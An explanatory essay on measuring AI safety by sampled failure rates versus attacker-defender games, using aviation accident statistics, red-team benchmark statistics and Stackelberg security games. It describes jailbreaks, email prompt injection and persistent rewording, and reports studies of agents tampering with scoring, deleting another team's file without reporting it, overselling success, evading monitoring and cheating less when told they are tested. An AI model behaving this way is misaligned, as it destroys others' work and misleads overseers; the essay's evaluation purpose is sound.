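# Measuring AI safety by failure rates or by attacker-defender games

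## Why accidents and attacks are counted differently

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems usually want a number for how safe a particular system is, and two kinds are in use. One is a frequency, which testers get by counting how often the system does something harmful or wrong in a sample of uses. The other is the harm that results when an attacker makes the best available move against the system's defences, which game theorists treat as the value of a game. The two can be very far apart for the same system. A chatbot may go wrong in one ordinary conversation out of a hundred thousand and still fail within an hour when somebody tries to break it.

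Accidents and attacks are counted differently because an attacker can target a known flaw. A gust of wind or a worn bolt might expose that flaw once in a million flights, but an attacker who has read about it in the safety report can exploit it on every flight.

### What can go wrong with a chatbot

A chatbot that answers questions about trains may sometimes unintentionally give the wrong time for the last train, leaving a traveller to find a hotel. A tester can sample 10,000 questions that travellers have really asked, find 30 wrong answers and report a failure rate of 0.3%. A failure rate is the share of uses, sampled from a stated population, in which the system does something harmful or wrong. The figure applies to questions like those in the sample and is weak evidence about any others.

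Suppose a man asks a general-purpose chatbot for a letter that will trick his elderly neighbour into giving up her bank details. The model refuses, because its developer trained it to. He keeps rewording the request until the model writes the letter. His final wording is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material a model reads, in order to turn the model against its user, who is the victim. Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant sort her email, and a stranger sends her a message containing hidden instructions for the assistant. Although she has done nothing unusual, the assistant reads the message along with all the others, follows the instructions and forwards her bank statement to the stranger.

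Fraudulent letters written with a chatbot could also be measured as a failure rate, by dividing the number of such letters by the total number of conversations. The rate would be tiny because few people attempt fraud. But it could double without any change to the model if twice as many swindlers used it, or if one of them posted a working jailbreak on a forum. The rate therefore depends on the number and skill of the attackers at the time, as well as on the model itself.

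Testers who care about attacks therefore begin by writing a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. For the email assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who wants financial papers, can send messages but cannot see how the assistant works, and will try for one evening. A red team, meaning people or programs that play the attacker in a test, then tries to carry out the attack described in the threat model.

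### Six fatal accidents, or two

Aviation has dealt with this problem for much longer than AI has, and it keeps better records. It usually measures safety by a failure rate. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, publishes one every year. The latest is 1.32 accidents per million flights, based on 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025 (IATA, 2026).

The awkward year is 2001. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and keeps the country's statistics on them. For that year the airline table in the NTSB's *Aviation Statistical Reports* has 6 fatal accidents and 10,954,832 departures. It also has a rate of fatal accidents per 100,000 departures, which is 0.018. A reader with a calculator cannot get there from six:

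6 ÷ 10,954,832 × 100,000 = 0.055

2 ÷ 10,954,832 × 100,000 = 0.018

According to a footnote, the board includes suicide, sabotage and terrorism in its totals for accidents and deaths but leaves them out when it computes the rates. The four missing accidents are the crashes of the airliners that hijackers seized on September 11.

The NTSB's fuller review of the year, *U.S. Air Carrier Operations, Calendar Year 2001* (2006), includes two accidents in the US fatal accident rate. On August 5 a propeller struck and killed an airline employee at Reagan National Airport in Washington. On November 12 American Airlines flight 587 crashed into a New York neighbourhood shortly after take-off, killing 260 people aboard and 5 on the ground. The four hijackings on September 11 killed 265 people aboard and 2,727 on the ground. In this review the board excludes them from the accident count as well as the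 rate, explaining only that accident reviews typically exclude criminal acts.

When the NTSB released the 2001 figures, it noted that it had also left illegal acts out of the rates for earlier years, so it did not create the rule to make the industry look safer in 2001. For 1994, for example, the table lists 23 accidents, but the overall rate counts only 22 of them.

The rule is also justified because the rate works as a forecast. From 2002 to 2006, the table has 9 fatal accidents in about 53.9 million departures, or 0.017 per 100,000. Projecting the 2001 rate of 0.018 forward would have given about ten accidents, while projecting 0.055 would have given about thirty. The 2001 rate is based on only two accidents, so the close match is partly luck. Still, wear, weather and human error continue from year to year much as before, and a rate can capture that. The hijackings were different because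 one group carried out a single plan in one morning, against weaknesses that airlines and governments then set about closing.

Adding the hijackings back would not make the rate a good measure of the danger either. The fatal accident rate for 2001 would be 0.055, still lower than the 0.061 for 1996, which had five fatal accidents among fewer departures. For accidents of every severity, the four extra events would raise the 2001 rate from 0.383 to 0.420, or by about a tenth. A measure that rates 2001 as safer than 1996, even with the September 11 attacks included, leaves out whatever people fear about such attacks, and choosing more carefully which events to include would not fix that.

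The airlines' trade body draws a similar line. In its report on 2024, IATA (2025) counted 244 deaths on board. It left out two aircraft brought down in conflict zones, one in Kazakhstan with 38 deaths and one in Sudan with 5, because it classes such events as matters of security. Including them would have raised the death toll by more than a sixth. The effect on a single region can be starker. For the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, IATA reported no accidents at all in 2024 and a fatality risk of zero, in the year when the Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft came down in Kazakhstan. IATA has since revised its accident counts for 2024 under new criteria, and the region's fatality risk for that year is still zero. (The line does not quite follow intent, since IATA's director general speaks of aircraft as targets of military operations whether "deliberate or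 accidental".)

### Two rules for one aeroplane

Accident statistics describe what has already happened, but a manufacturer has to persuade a regulator that a new type of airliner will be safe enough before it carries passengers. This assessment also uses one method for breakdowns and another for attacks.

US rules on aircraft breakdowns require that a catastrophic failure, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines this in its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. Less severe failures may be more frequent. The limit is about one in ten million per flight hour for a failure that might kill or badly injure a small number of passengers.

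The average is the number of times engineers expect the failure to happen over the lives of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. Together they fly 90 million hours, so at a rate of one in a billion per flight hour, the expected number of occurrences is 0.09. The chance that any one such failure ever happens in the fleet is therefore less than one in ten.

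No manufacturer can fly a prototype for billions of hours to measure a very low failure rate, so engineers mostly calculate it by multiplying probabilities. If a system has three separate channels, and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given hour, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation is only right if the failures are independent. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic.

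Good engineering can keep accidents independent, by separating the wiring or using different parts, but an attacker looks for whatever the three channels still have in common. The one-in-a-billion figure was never meant to cover attacks. The FAA wants manufacturers to allow for external events such as gusts, lightning, bird strikes and baggage fires, but its definition of those events explicitly excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts.

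ICAO's *Global Cyber Risk Considerations* (2025), guidance from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, illustrates the difference with a text message from an air traffic controller instructing a pilot to climb. The safety target is for false instructions of this kind to go undetected no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. One safeguard is a check code that the system calculates from the content of the message. If noise on the line garbles the message, the code no longer matches and the system rejects the message. This works well against noise, but an attacker who can replace the message with an order to descend can also replace the code. The chance that noise defeats the check therefore has no bearing on whether the attack succeeds.

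ICAO also notes that safety experts often state likelihood as occurrences per flight hour, while security experts tend to use a five-step scale based on an attacker's capability and the evidence of intent. In ICAO's example, the tampered message scores 2 out of 5 for likelihood and 3 out of 5 for impact. Multiplying these scores together, and then by 0.8 for weak protection, gives 4.8 on a scale that runs to 25, which ICAO classes as low. So a safeguard can be useless against an attacker without the overall risk being high. ICAO still calls the first score a likelihood, although terrorism analysts have argued at length about whether anyone can sensibly put a probability on an attacker's choices.

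The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a separate method for electronic attack, set out in its acceptable means of compliance (AMC) document *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020). The manufacturer identifies what an intruder might want to reach, traces the possible paths to it and works out how each attack would affect the safety of the flight. It then judges the risk by combining the severity of the outcome with the difficulty of the attack. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer adds protection and repeats the assessment until every remaining risk is acceptable. EASA sets no probability per flight hour in this procedure. Where necessary, it asks for tests that approach the aircraft's defences from the perspective of a potential adversary, a practice also known as red-teaming.

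EASA expects manufacturers to continue this work after the aircraft enters service by assessing new threats that earlier assessments did not foresee. Publishing a paper does not change how often bolts break, but it can weaken a defence against intruders overnight, even if nothing about the aircraft has changed.

An airliner sold in both the US and Europe has to satisfy both regulators, and the FAA now shares the European view that the older rules are inadequate for security. In its proposed regulation, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), the FAA calls its existing rules "inadequate and inappropriate" for the weaknesses that come with connecting aircraft systems to networks. Those rules include the one behind the one-in-a-billion target. Since the Boeing 787, the agency has filled the gap by writing special conditions for individual designs, 68 of them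 between 2013 and 2022. The new regulation was still a proposal in July 2026, when the US Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the subject.

The GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) mentions that nobody has reported a successful cyberattack on an aircraft's electronics. That is a failure rate of zero over a very large number of flights, and no one would worry about a component with that record. The report still treats the systems as at risk because each new connection to other systems gives attackers more opportunities. This seems right, since a clean record is strong evidence that random failures, which could have happened on any of those flights, are rare. It is much weaker evidence about attackers, who may not have tried yet or may have only recently acquired the means.

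A failure rate for an airliner or a chatbot estimates how often the system will go wrong in actual use. The assessments that EASA asks for, and the red team's attempts on a chatbot, are meant to show how much harm someone with a given amount of knowledge, time and money could do by trying to make the system fail.

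## What a failure rate measures

A failure rate is an average over uses. Take the chatbot that answers questions about trains. Each question x has some chance h(x) of getting a wrong answer. That chance can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same question correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon. Let D be the population of uses, and D(x) the share of it that x makes up. The failure rate p is then

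p = Σ D(x) × h(x)

with the sum running over every use in the population. Statisticians call p the expectation of h over the distribution D.

Suppose 90% of travellers' questions are about the ordinary timetable and 10% are about replacement buses. The chatbot gets 0.1% of the timetable questions and 2.1% of the bus questions wrong, so its failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2.1%, or 0.3%. On a weekend of engineering works, half of all questions may be about buses, and the failure rate rises to 1.1% even though the chatbot is no worse at either kind of question.

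A tester, who knows neither D nor h, runs n trials, counts k failures and reports k/n. This is a fair estimate of p under four conditions: the uses in the test resemble real ones, the trials are roughly independent, the population stays much the same between the test and the period the estimate covers, and whoever judges the answers recognises failures reliably.

### How tests depart from real use

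Researchers often test AI safety with harmful requests they write themselves, because a random sample of conversations would contain very few. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two widely used lists of such requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared wording, the listed prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A second method, which compares meaning more than wording, gave nearly the same figures.

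Kaur points out that those real queries came from ordinary users, so the lists could still be close to what attackers type. Nobody has published a large enough collection of real attacks to check. Without some link between the test and real use, even a perfect score can't be used to estimate the failure rate in deployment, since all the failures could occur in a kind of use that the test left out.

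Test results can also easily fail to be independent. If a tester writes 520 prompts by rewording a few dozen ideas, a model that handles one version well will probably handle its near-copies well too. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of near-copies and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

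Testers also have to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is the document that Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model. Anthropic found that four of 328 prompts (1.2%) produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. With so few failures, the 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, and one of the four prompts went wrong in only about half of its answers. A user gets one answer at a time, and the published figures aren't detailed enough to calculate the failure rate per answer.

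Trials can even influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, in networks of 256 where neighbours could see each other's work. Among agents with a neighbour that cheated, 44% cheated too, compared with 2% of the others. A count of cheats in one such network is therefore much less reliable than a count from 256 agents working separately, because one early cheat can lead to many more.

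The judge is often another AI model, and it misses some failures. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses one to detect cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* therefore presents the resulting rates as lower bounds.

### What 520 clean answers prove

Suppose all four conditions hold and the system passes every one of n trials. If its true failure rate is p, it passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

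(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model that answers all of them safely could still have a failure rate of up to 3/520, or about 0.58%. (Without the approximation the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174.)

The bound is the highest failure rate at which a clean result would not be surprising. If the true rate were 0.58%, about one test in twenty would come back clean by luck, and at higher rates fewer would. The true rate may well be far below the bound, but the test gives no grounds for assuming so. At a rate of 0.58%, a service that handles a million requests a day of the kind tested would fail about 5,800 times a day.

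Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, and reaching aviation's one in a billion per hour would take three billion flight hours without one. Aircraft engineers instead multiply the failure rates of separate channels, but a language model has no obvious separate channels.

### When a clean test should change someone's mind

Kaur compares two rival hypotheses to work out how much a clean result should affect a regulator's opinion, which an upper bound does not settle. Suppose a developer says that new training has cut a model's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, and then runs 520 prompts without a failure. A model at the old rate would have no failures 59.4% of the time (0.999^520 = 0.594), and a model at the new rate would have none 77.1% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77.

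The likelihood ratio is what we multiply the odds that the model still has the higher rate by after seeing the result. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence, so 0.77 is only weak evidence against the higher rate. A regulator who started at 50% would move to about 44%.

The same 520 prompts provide much stronger evidence when failures are more common. If the rival rates are 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is about 0.07, and the regulator's probability for the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. Because the value of a safety benchmark depends on how rare the harm is, Kaur disagrees with people who dismiss such benchmarks as close to worthless.

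Kaur also calculates the chance of false certification, which is the chance that a model with a given failure rate passes a test without a single failure. At a failure rate of 1%, a tester needs 299 prompts to keep this chance below 5%. Solving the rule of three for the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer, since 3 divided by 0.01 is 300. A harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many prompts. The last column of the table gives the number of prompts a model must pass without failure to halve the odds that it has the higher failure rate rather than one half as large.

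| Failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts come back clean | Prompts to hold false certification below 5% | Clean prompts to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 138 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 1,386 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 13,862 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 138,629 |

Halving the odds takes about 1.39/p prompts with no failures. A tester who can run at most 100,000 independent prompts therefore can't halve the odds for any harm rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even if the model passes every prompt. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in belief that one result can produce on a given budget.

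That figure depends on the number of prompts and the standard of evidence. A million independent prompts would lower the boundary tenfold, although a tester might struggle to write that many without merely varying a few thousand ideas. A tester could also easily require more than a halving of the odds. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. That regulator should want the odds to fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%.

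Comparing a failure rate of p with a rate of zero, instead of with half of p, lowers the boundary only by half, to about 7 in a million. The boundary remains because a test of 100,000 prompts will probably contain no failures when the rate is that low, whether or not the model is safe. Kaur does not claim that the rate of any particular catastrophic harm, such as help with a biological weapon, is below the boundary, and nobody has measured those rates well enough to know.

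A single failure can be stronger evidence than no failures, and which failure rate it supports depends on the rates being compared. If the true rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, one failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, a larger change than no failures would produce. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a tester would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower, so finding only one is evidence for the lower rate.

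Searching for rare harms is a more efficient way to get evidence about them. In another of Kaur's illustrations, a red team's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. If unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. An attack success rate, the share of attack goals achieved, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same attacks succeed against an acceptable model.

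### Cheating in 25 scenarios

The AI security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking them. It publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched on December 1, 2026. A model's failure rate is the percentage of runs in which it cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models tested, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an article on the technology site Paktechstan.

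Cheating here covers tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

These percentages are averages over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote, with each scenario counting equally. The scenarios are not a sample of the jobs that companies give to agents, and nobody knows how often real jobs offer the same temptations, so a buyer cannot conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat on 8 jobs in every 1,000. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. An agent that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does an agent that cheats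 in 4% of runs in every scenario. The difference matters a great deal to a company whose work resembles that one scenario.

With only 25 scenarios, the uncertainty is also large. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval is too wide to rank it confidently against models a few points away, though the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

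Small changes to a test can also change a cheating rate a lot. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with the basic instructions and in 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Some models cheated more under the stricter wording. Which rate is more relevant to a company depends on whether its own instructions include such warnings.

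A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting built to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a model that guesses it is being tested will have a lower failure rate in the test than in real use, and a larger sample will not correct this.

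*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) avoids some of these problems by examining 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from Zhang's own research group, Transluce. Severe cases of overselling success and of evading monitoring each appeared in around 2% of sessions. These figures are much closer to failure rates in the formula's sense, although the population is still only the programmers whose sessions are in the sample.

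Failures seen in real use don't give a failure rate without a count of all uses. The website behind *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected from public posts 3,607 incidents of agents misbehaving, and rates 3.4% of them as severe. That figure is a share of reported incidents, not of all uses, and people tend not to post when an agent has done its job properly.

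### When users ask again

The condition that the population stays stable is the easiest to overlook, because it can fail while the system stays the same. Suppose a chatbot should refuse to tell people what dose of a prescription medicine to take. It wrongly answers 1% of plainly worded requests, but 31% of requests reworded in one particular way. In the week of the safety test, 5% of requests use that rewording, so the failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 31%, or 2.5%. Refused users then try other phrasings, and some tell their friends what worked. A few months later, 40% of requests use that rewording, which raises the failure rate to 13% by changing D in the formula while h stays the same.

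Some people do reword their requests. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes an undergraduate who asked the chatbot why it was qualified for a job looking after a student residence. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer such a question, and got an outline followed by a sample answer. The request was harmless, so nobody would count the final answer as a failure, but a person with a harmful request could reword it in the same way. Other students gave up, including one who typed an insult and left.

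An experiment with simulated users shows more clearly how far persistence can move a rate. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three models on two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. At the first reply, between 85% and 100% of answers were safe, depending on the model and the request. The range fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the fifty-first, although the models' weights, the numbers set by training, did not change.

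For these requests, a tester who sampled only first replies would have reported a failure rate of at most 15%, and one who sampled only last replies would have reported at least 56%. Both figures would be correct for the replies sampled, but neither is the share of users who eventually get what they want, because Salmani and Lewis continued each conversation after the first unsafe answer and counted every reply.

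Over the longer conversations, the share of safe replies went on falling even though the share of user messages that an automatic classifier labelled safe generally rose. Salmani and Lewis suspect that earlier concessions, which remain in the conversation, make further ones more likely. They also acknowledge that an innocent-looking follow-up may still pursue the original aim. The study used only two requests, one classifier and no human users, so its exact percentages can't be assumed to hold for other chatbots.

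Asking again does not always help, either, because a refusal can make the next one more likely. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models cybersecurity requests that could come from a defender or an attacker, and varied the conversation leading up to each request. Models complied with 75.3% of the requests when asked directly, 81.0% when the conversation included an earlier request that had been accepted, and 57.8% when it included one that had been refused. These earlier conversations were scripted, however, whereas Salmani and Lewis's simulated users could respond to what the model had just written.

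The mix of requests also changes over time for ordinary reasons. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. In the biggest change, of 14.9 percentage points, people moved from spelling out the action they wanted to leaving the model to infer it. A test written in 2023 would therefore be somewhat out of date even for harmless uses.

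This may happen more because new users arrive than because existing users learn. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), an analysis of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over time, found that individual users changed their habits very little, and that the population shifted mainly because new users behaved differently from early ones. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) similarly found that people settle into a way of phrasing things early on and rarely try new kinds of expression afterwards. However, it measured this by comparing the opening messages of separate sessions, so it would not detect someone who rewords a request after a refusal. Most people may well keep their habits from one session to the next, while users who are refused try again immediately. It makes no difference to the failure rate whether old users changed or new ones arrived, but a tester who wants to predict the next change needs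 to know.

Machine learning researchers call a general version of this problem performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, writes the population as D(θ), where θ is the model in use. Deploying a different model can change the population. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add changes that would have happened anyway, so the population depends on both the model and the date. For example, a chatbot's refusals lead some users to reword their requests, while exam season may bring in thousands of students who would have come regardless of the chatbot's behavior.

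A developer who compares a new model with an old one by running both on last month's conversations can get a misleading result. Those conversations include the rewordings that users found to get past the old model. The new model may refuse nearly all of them and look much safer, until its own users have had a month to find out which wordings it accepts.

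## Safety as the value of a game between attacker and defender

Users who reword refused requests gradually change the population of uses, but an attacker who studies a defence before striking can change it completely by aiming every attack where the defence leaves the most to gain. A tester can't sample this population in advance because it depends on the defence. Game theorists instead calculate the defender's loss when the attacker makes the best available choice, and look for the defence that minimises this loss.

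The usual model is the Stackelberg security game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets where one firm moves first and another responds. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, define it by a list of targets, a limited number of guards or other resources, and four payoffs for each target. The payoffs are what the defender and the attacker each get from an attack on the target when it is covered and when it is not. Covering a target must help the defender and hurt the attacker, but the payoffs can otherwise be anything.

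The defender moves first by committing to a probability of covering each target. The attacker learns these probabilities, though not where the guards will be on the day, and works out the expected payoff from each target:

(chance it is covered) × (payoff if covered) + (chance it is uncovered) × (payoff if uncovered)

The attacker then strikes the target with the highest figure. This is the attacker's best response, the best move for a player given what the other player does.

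### One inspector and two channels

Suppose a company's AI assistant receives outside documents through an upload page (channel A) and email (channel B). A fraudster wants to slip in a document with hidden instructions. The company has one inspector, who can check everything that arrives on one channel each day. An attack on an unchecked channel costs the company 10 on A and 4 on B, in thousands of dollars, while an attack on a checked channel costs nothing. For now, assume that the fraudster gains whatever the company loses.

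If the inspector always guards A, the fraudster uses B and the company loses 4. If the inspector always guards B, it loses 10. The company can do better by choosing at random each morning, guarding A with probability q. Its expected losses are then

attack on A: 10 × (1 − q)

attack on B: 4 × q

Raising q makes A safer and B more dangerous. The fraudster will pick whichever loss is larger, so the company wants the larger one to be as small as possible, and that happens when the two are equal:

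10 × (1 − q) = 4 × q

q = 10/14 = 5/7

The company guards A on an average of five days out of seven, and its average loss is 4 × 5/7, or about 2.86, whatever the fraudster does. If it guarded A less often, the fraudster could gain more than 2.86 by attacking A, and if it guarded A more often, the fraudster could gain more than 2.86 by attacking B. The game value is therefore about 2.86, which is the defender's loss when it chooses the best defence and the attacker makes the best reply.

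A company that relied on its records might choose a very different defence. Suppose 90% of past failures were on B. If future attacks follow the same pattern, the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 × (1 − q) + 0.9 × 4 × q = 1 + 2.6q. This is lowest when q is zero, so the company would always guard B.

| Defence | Loss if attacks follow the past pattern | Loss against an attacker who looks |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard B | 1.00 | 10.00 |
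| Toss a coin each morning | 2.30 | 5.00 |
| Always guard A | 3.60 | 4.00 |
| Guard A with probability 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

The defence fitted to history is the best of the four in one column and the worst in the other, so the choice between it and the 5/7 defence depends on how likely the attacker is to look. The records may also be misleading, because if the inspector used to spend most days on A, attackers had a good reason to use B, and the 90% is partly a result of the old defence.

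The same method works for more targets. With n targets, k guards and a loss of L on each unguarded target, the defender equalises the losses that remain, and the game value is

V = (n − k) ÷ (the sum of 1/L over all targets)

For the two channels this gives 1 ÷ (1/10 + 1/4), or 2.86 again. If the company hired a second inspector for half the days, k would rise to 1.5 and the value would fall to 1.43. The company can work out what extra protection is worth, which it could not do from a failure rate alone. The formula only applies to targets worth guarding. A third channel with a loss of 1 should get no inspections, because an attacker who can get 2.86 elsewhere has no reason to use it.

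This calculation still uses failure rates. Suppose the inspector misses 20% of malicious documents on the channel being checked. The company should then guard A with probability 0.82, and the game value rises to 3.43. The company could measure that 20% by slipping test documents into the queue, but an attacker who knew which kinds of document the inspector tends to miss would send only those.

### What the attacker wants

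A game in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses is called zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues note that in these games, several ways of defining a solution give the same answer, and it doesn't matter who moves first. If the fraudster had to commit first, it could use A with probability 2/7, and the company would still lose 2.86 on average, whichever channel it guarded. The game value is therefore also the minimax value, the smallest worst-case loss the defender can guarantee.

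Real attackers often want something other than the defender's loss. A terrorist group may care about publicity or the cost of mounting the attack, and the games that security agencies have used are not zero-sum. Suppose the fraudster would gain 3 from an unguarded attack on A and 6 from one on B, perhaps because what comes in by email is easier to resell. The company would still lose 10 from A and 4 from B. The fraudster's expected gain is now 3 × (1 − q) from attacking A and 6 × q from attacking B, and these are equal when q is 1/3.

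The company would rather lose 4 than 10, so it wants the fraudster to choose B. The fraudster does so whenever q is above 1/3, and the company then loses 4 × q. The company should therefore lower q as far as it can without making A the better target. At exactly 1/3, the fraudster is indifferent between A and B, and the company loses 1.33 if the fraudster picks B and 6.67 if the fraudster picks A.

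Under the standard definition, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, an indifferent attacker chooses the option that is best for the defender, which makes the game value 1.33. The defender can usually get almost the same result without this assumption. If the company guards A with probability 0.34, the fraudster expects 2.04 from B and 1.98 from A, so he chooses B and the company loses 1.36.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that for almost all payoffs, if the best defence is random, the attacker has another reply that is just as good for the attacker and worse for the defender. A defender who moves slightly away from that defence is still close to this tie, so a small mistake by the attacker can still do the defender much more harm. In the example, a fraudster who carelessly chose A at q = 0.34 would give up only 0.06 but cost the company 6.6. Zero-sum games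 don't have this problem, since replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

Bulinski and colleagues recommend methods that allow for attackers who accept slightly less than their best payoff. If the company assumes the fraudster might give up as much as 0.3, it needs to guard A with probability just above 0.37, and its loss rises only to about 1.47. But this doesn't protect it from a larger mistake about what the fraudster wants. If an unguarded attack on A is really worth 4 to the fraudster rather than 3, A becomes the better target and the company loses about 6.3. The zero-sum defence, which guards A with probability 5/7, would have kept the loss to at most 2.86 whatever the fraudster's aims. Compared with that defence, relying on estimates of the attacker's payoffs can roughly halve the loss if they are right, but more than double it if they are wrong.

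Korzhyk and colleagues proved a result that makes the attacker's payoffs look even more important. When each guard can cover any one target, the defender's best probabilities are those that leave the attacker with the smallest possible gain, as the attacker values it. The company should therefore guard A a third of the time whether it would lose 10 or 100 from an attack there. Its own losses determine the game's value to it but don't affect the probabilities. Air marshals are an exception, because a marshal who flies out must also fly back and so can't cover just one flight.

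### Airports, flights and ferries

Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) write in *AI for Social Impact* that, as far as they know, Los Angeles International Airport was the first place to use these games. From 2007, the airport's police used a program called ARMOR to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints and when to send dog patrols through the terminals. The researchers based the payoffs on long interviews with airport security experts. They ultimately tied the payoffs to the number of people an attack might kill, using data on how many passengers were in each part of the airport at different times of day.

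The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on some US flights, adopted a related program, IRIS, in 2009. The Coast Guard used another, PROTECT, to schedule patrol boats, including escorts for ferries in New York, Boston and Houston. The Coast Guard oversees 361 ports, according to its *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012), which shows why it needed such a program. The port of Los Angeles also had PROTECT patrols by the time of *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016).

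Attacks on airports and ferries are so rare that it is hard to establish whether the programs made anyone safer. Perrault and colleagues, some of whom built the programs, acknowledge this difficulty for ARMOR. They report that police seized noticeably more firearms and drugs after adopting it and kept using it for ten years. With PROTECT, Coast Guard data showed that patrols had become less predictable. The service also reported more illicit activity in the port without using extra boats. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes at the time could explain part of the difference. They also concern smugglers more than the terrorists the researchers designed the programs to counter.

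The best test of the method was on fare dodgers in the Los Angeles rail system. The first inspection schedules failed in practice because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers. The researchers rebuilt the model to allow for interruptions and compared its schedules with the existing approach over 21 days in 2013. Officers following the new schedules caught significantly more people without tickets. This is good evidence that the method can improve a patrol schedule, though few fare dodgers study inspectors as carefully as a terrorist might.

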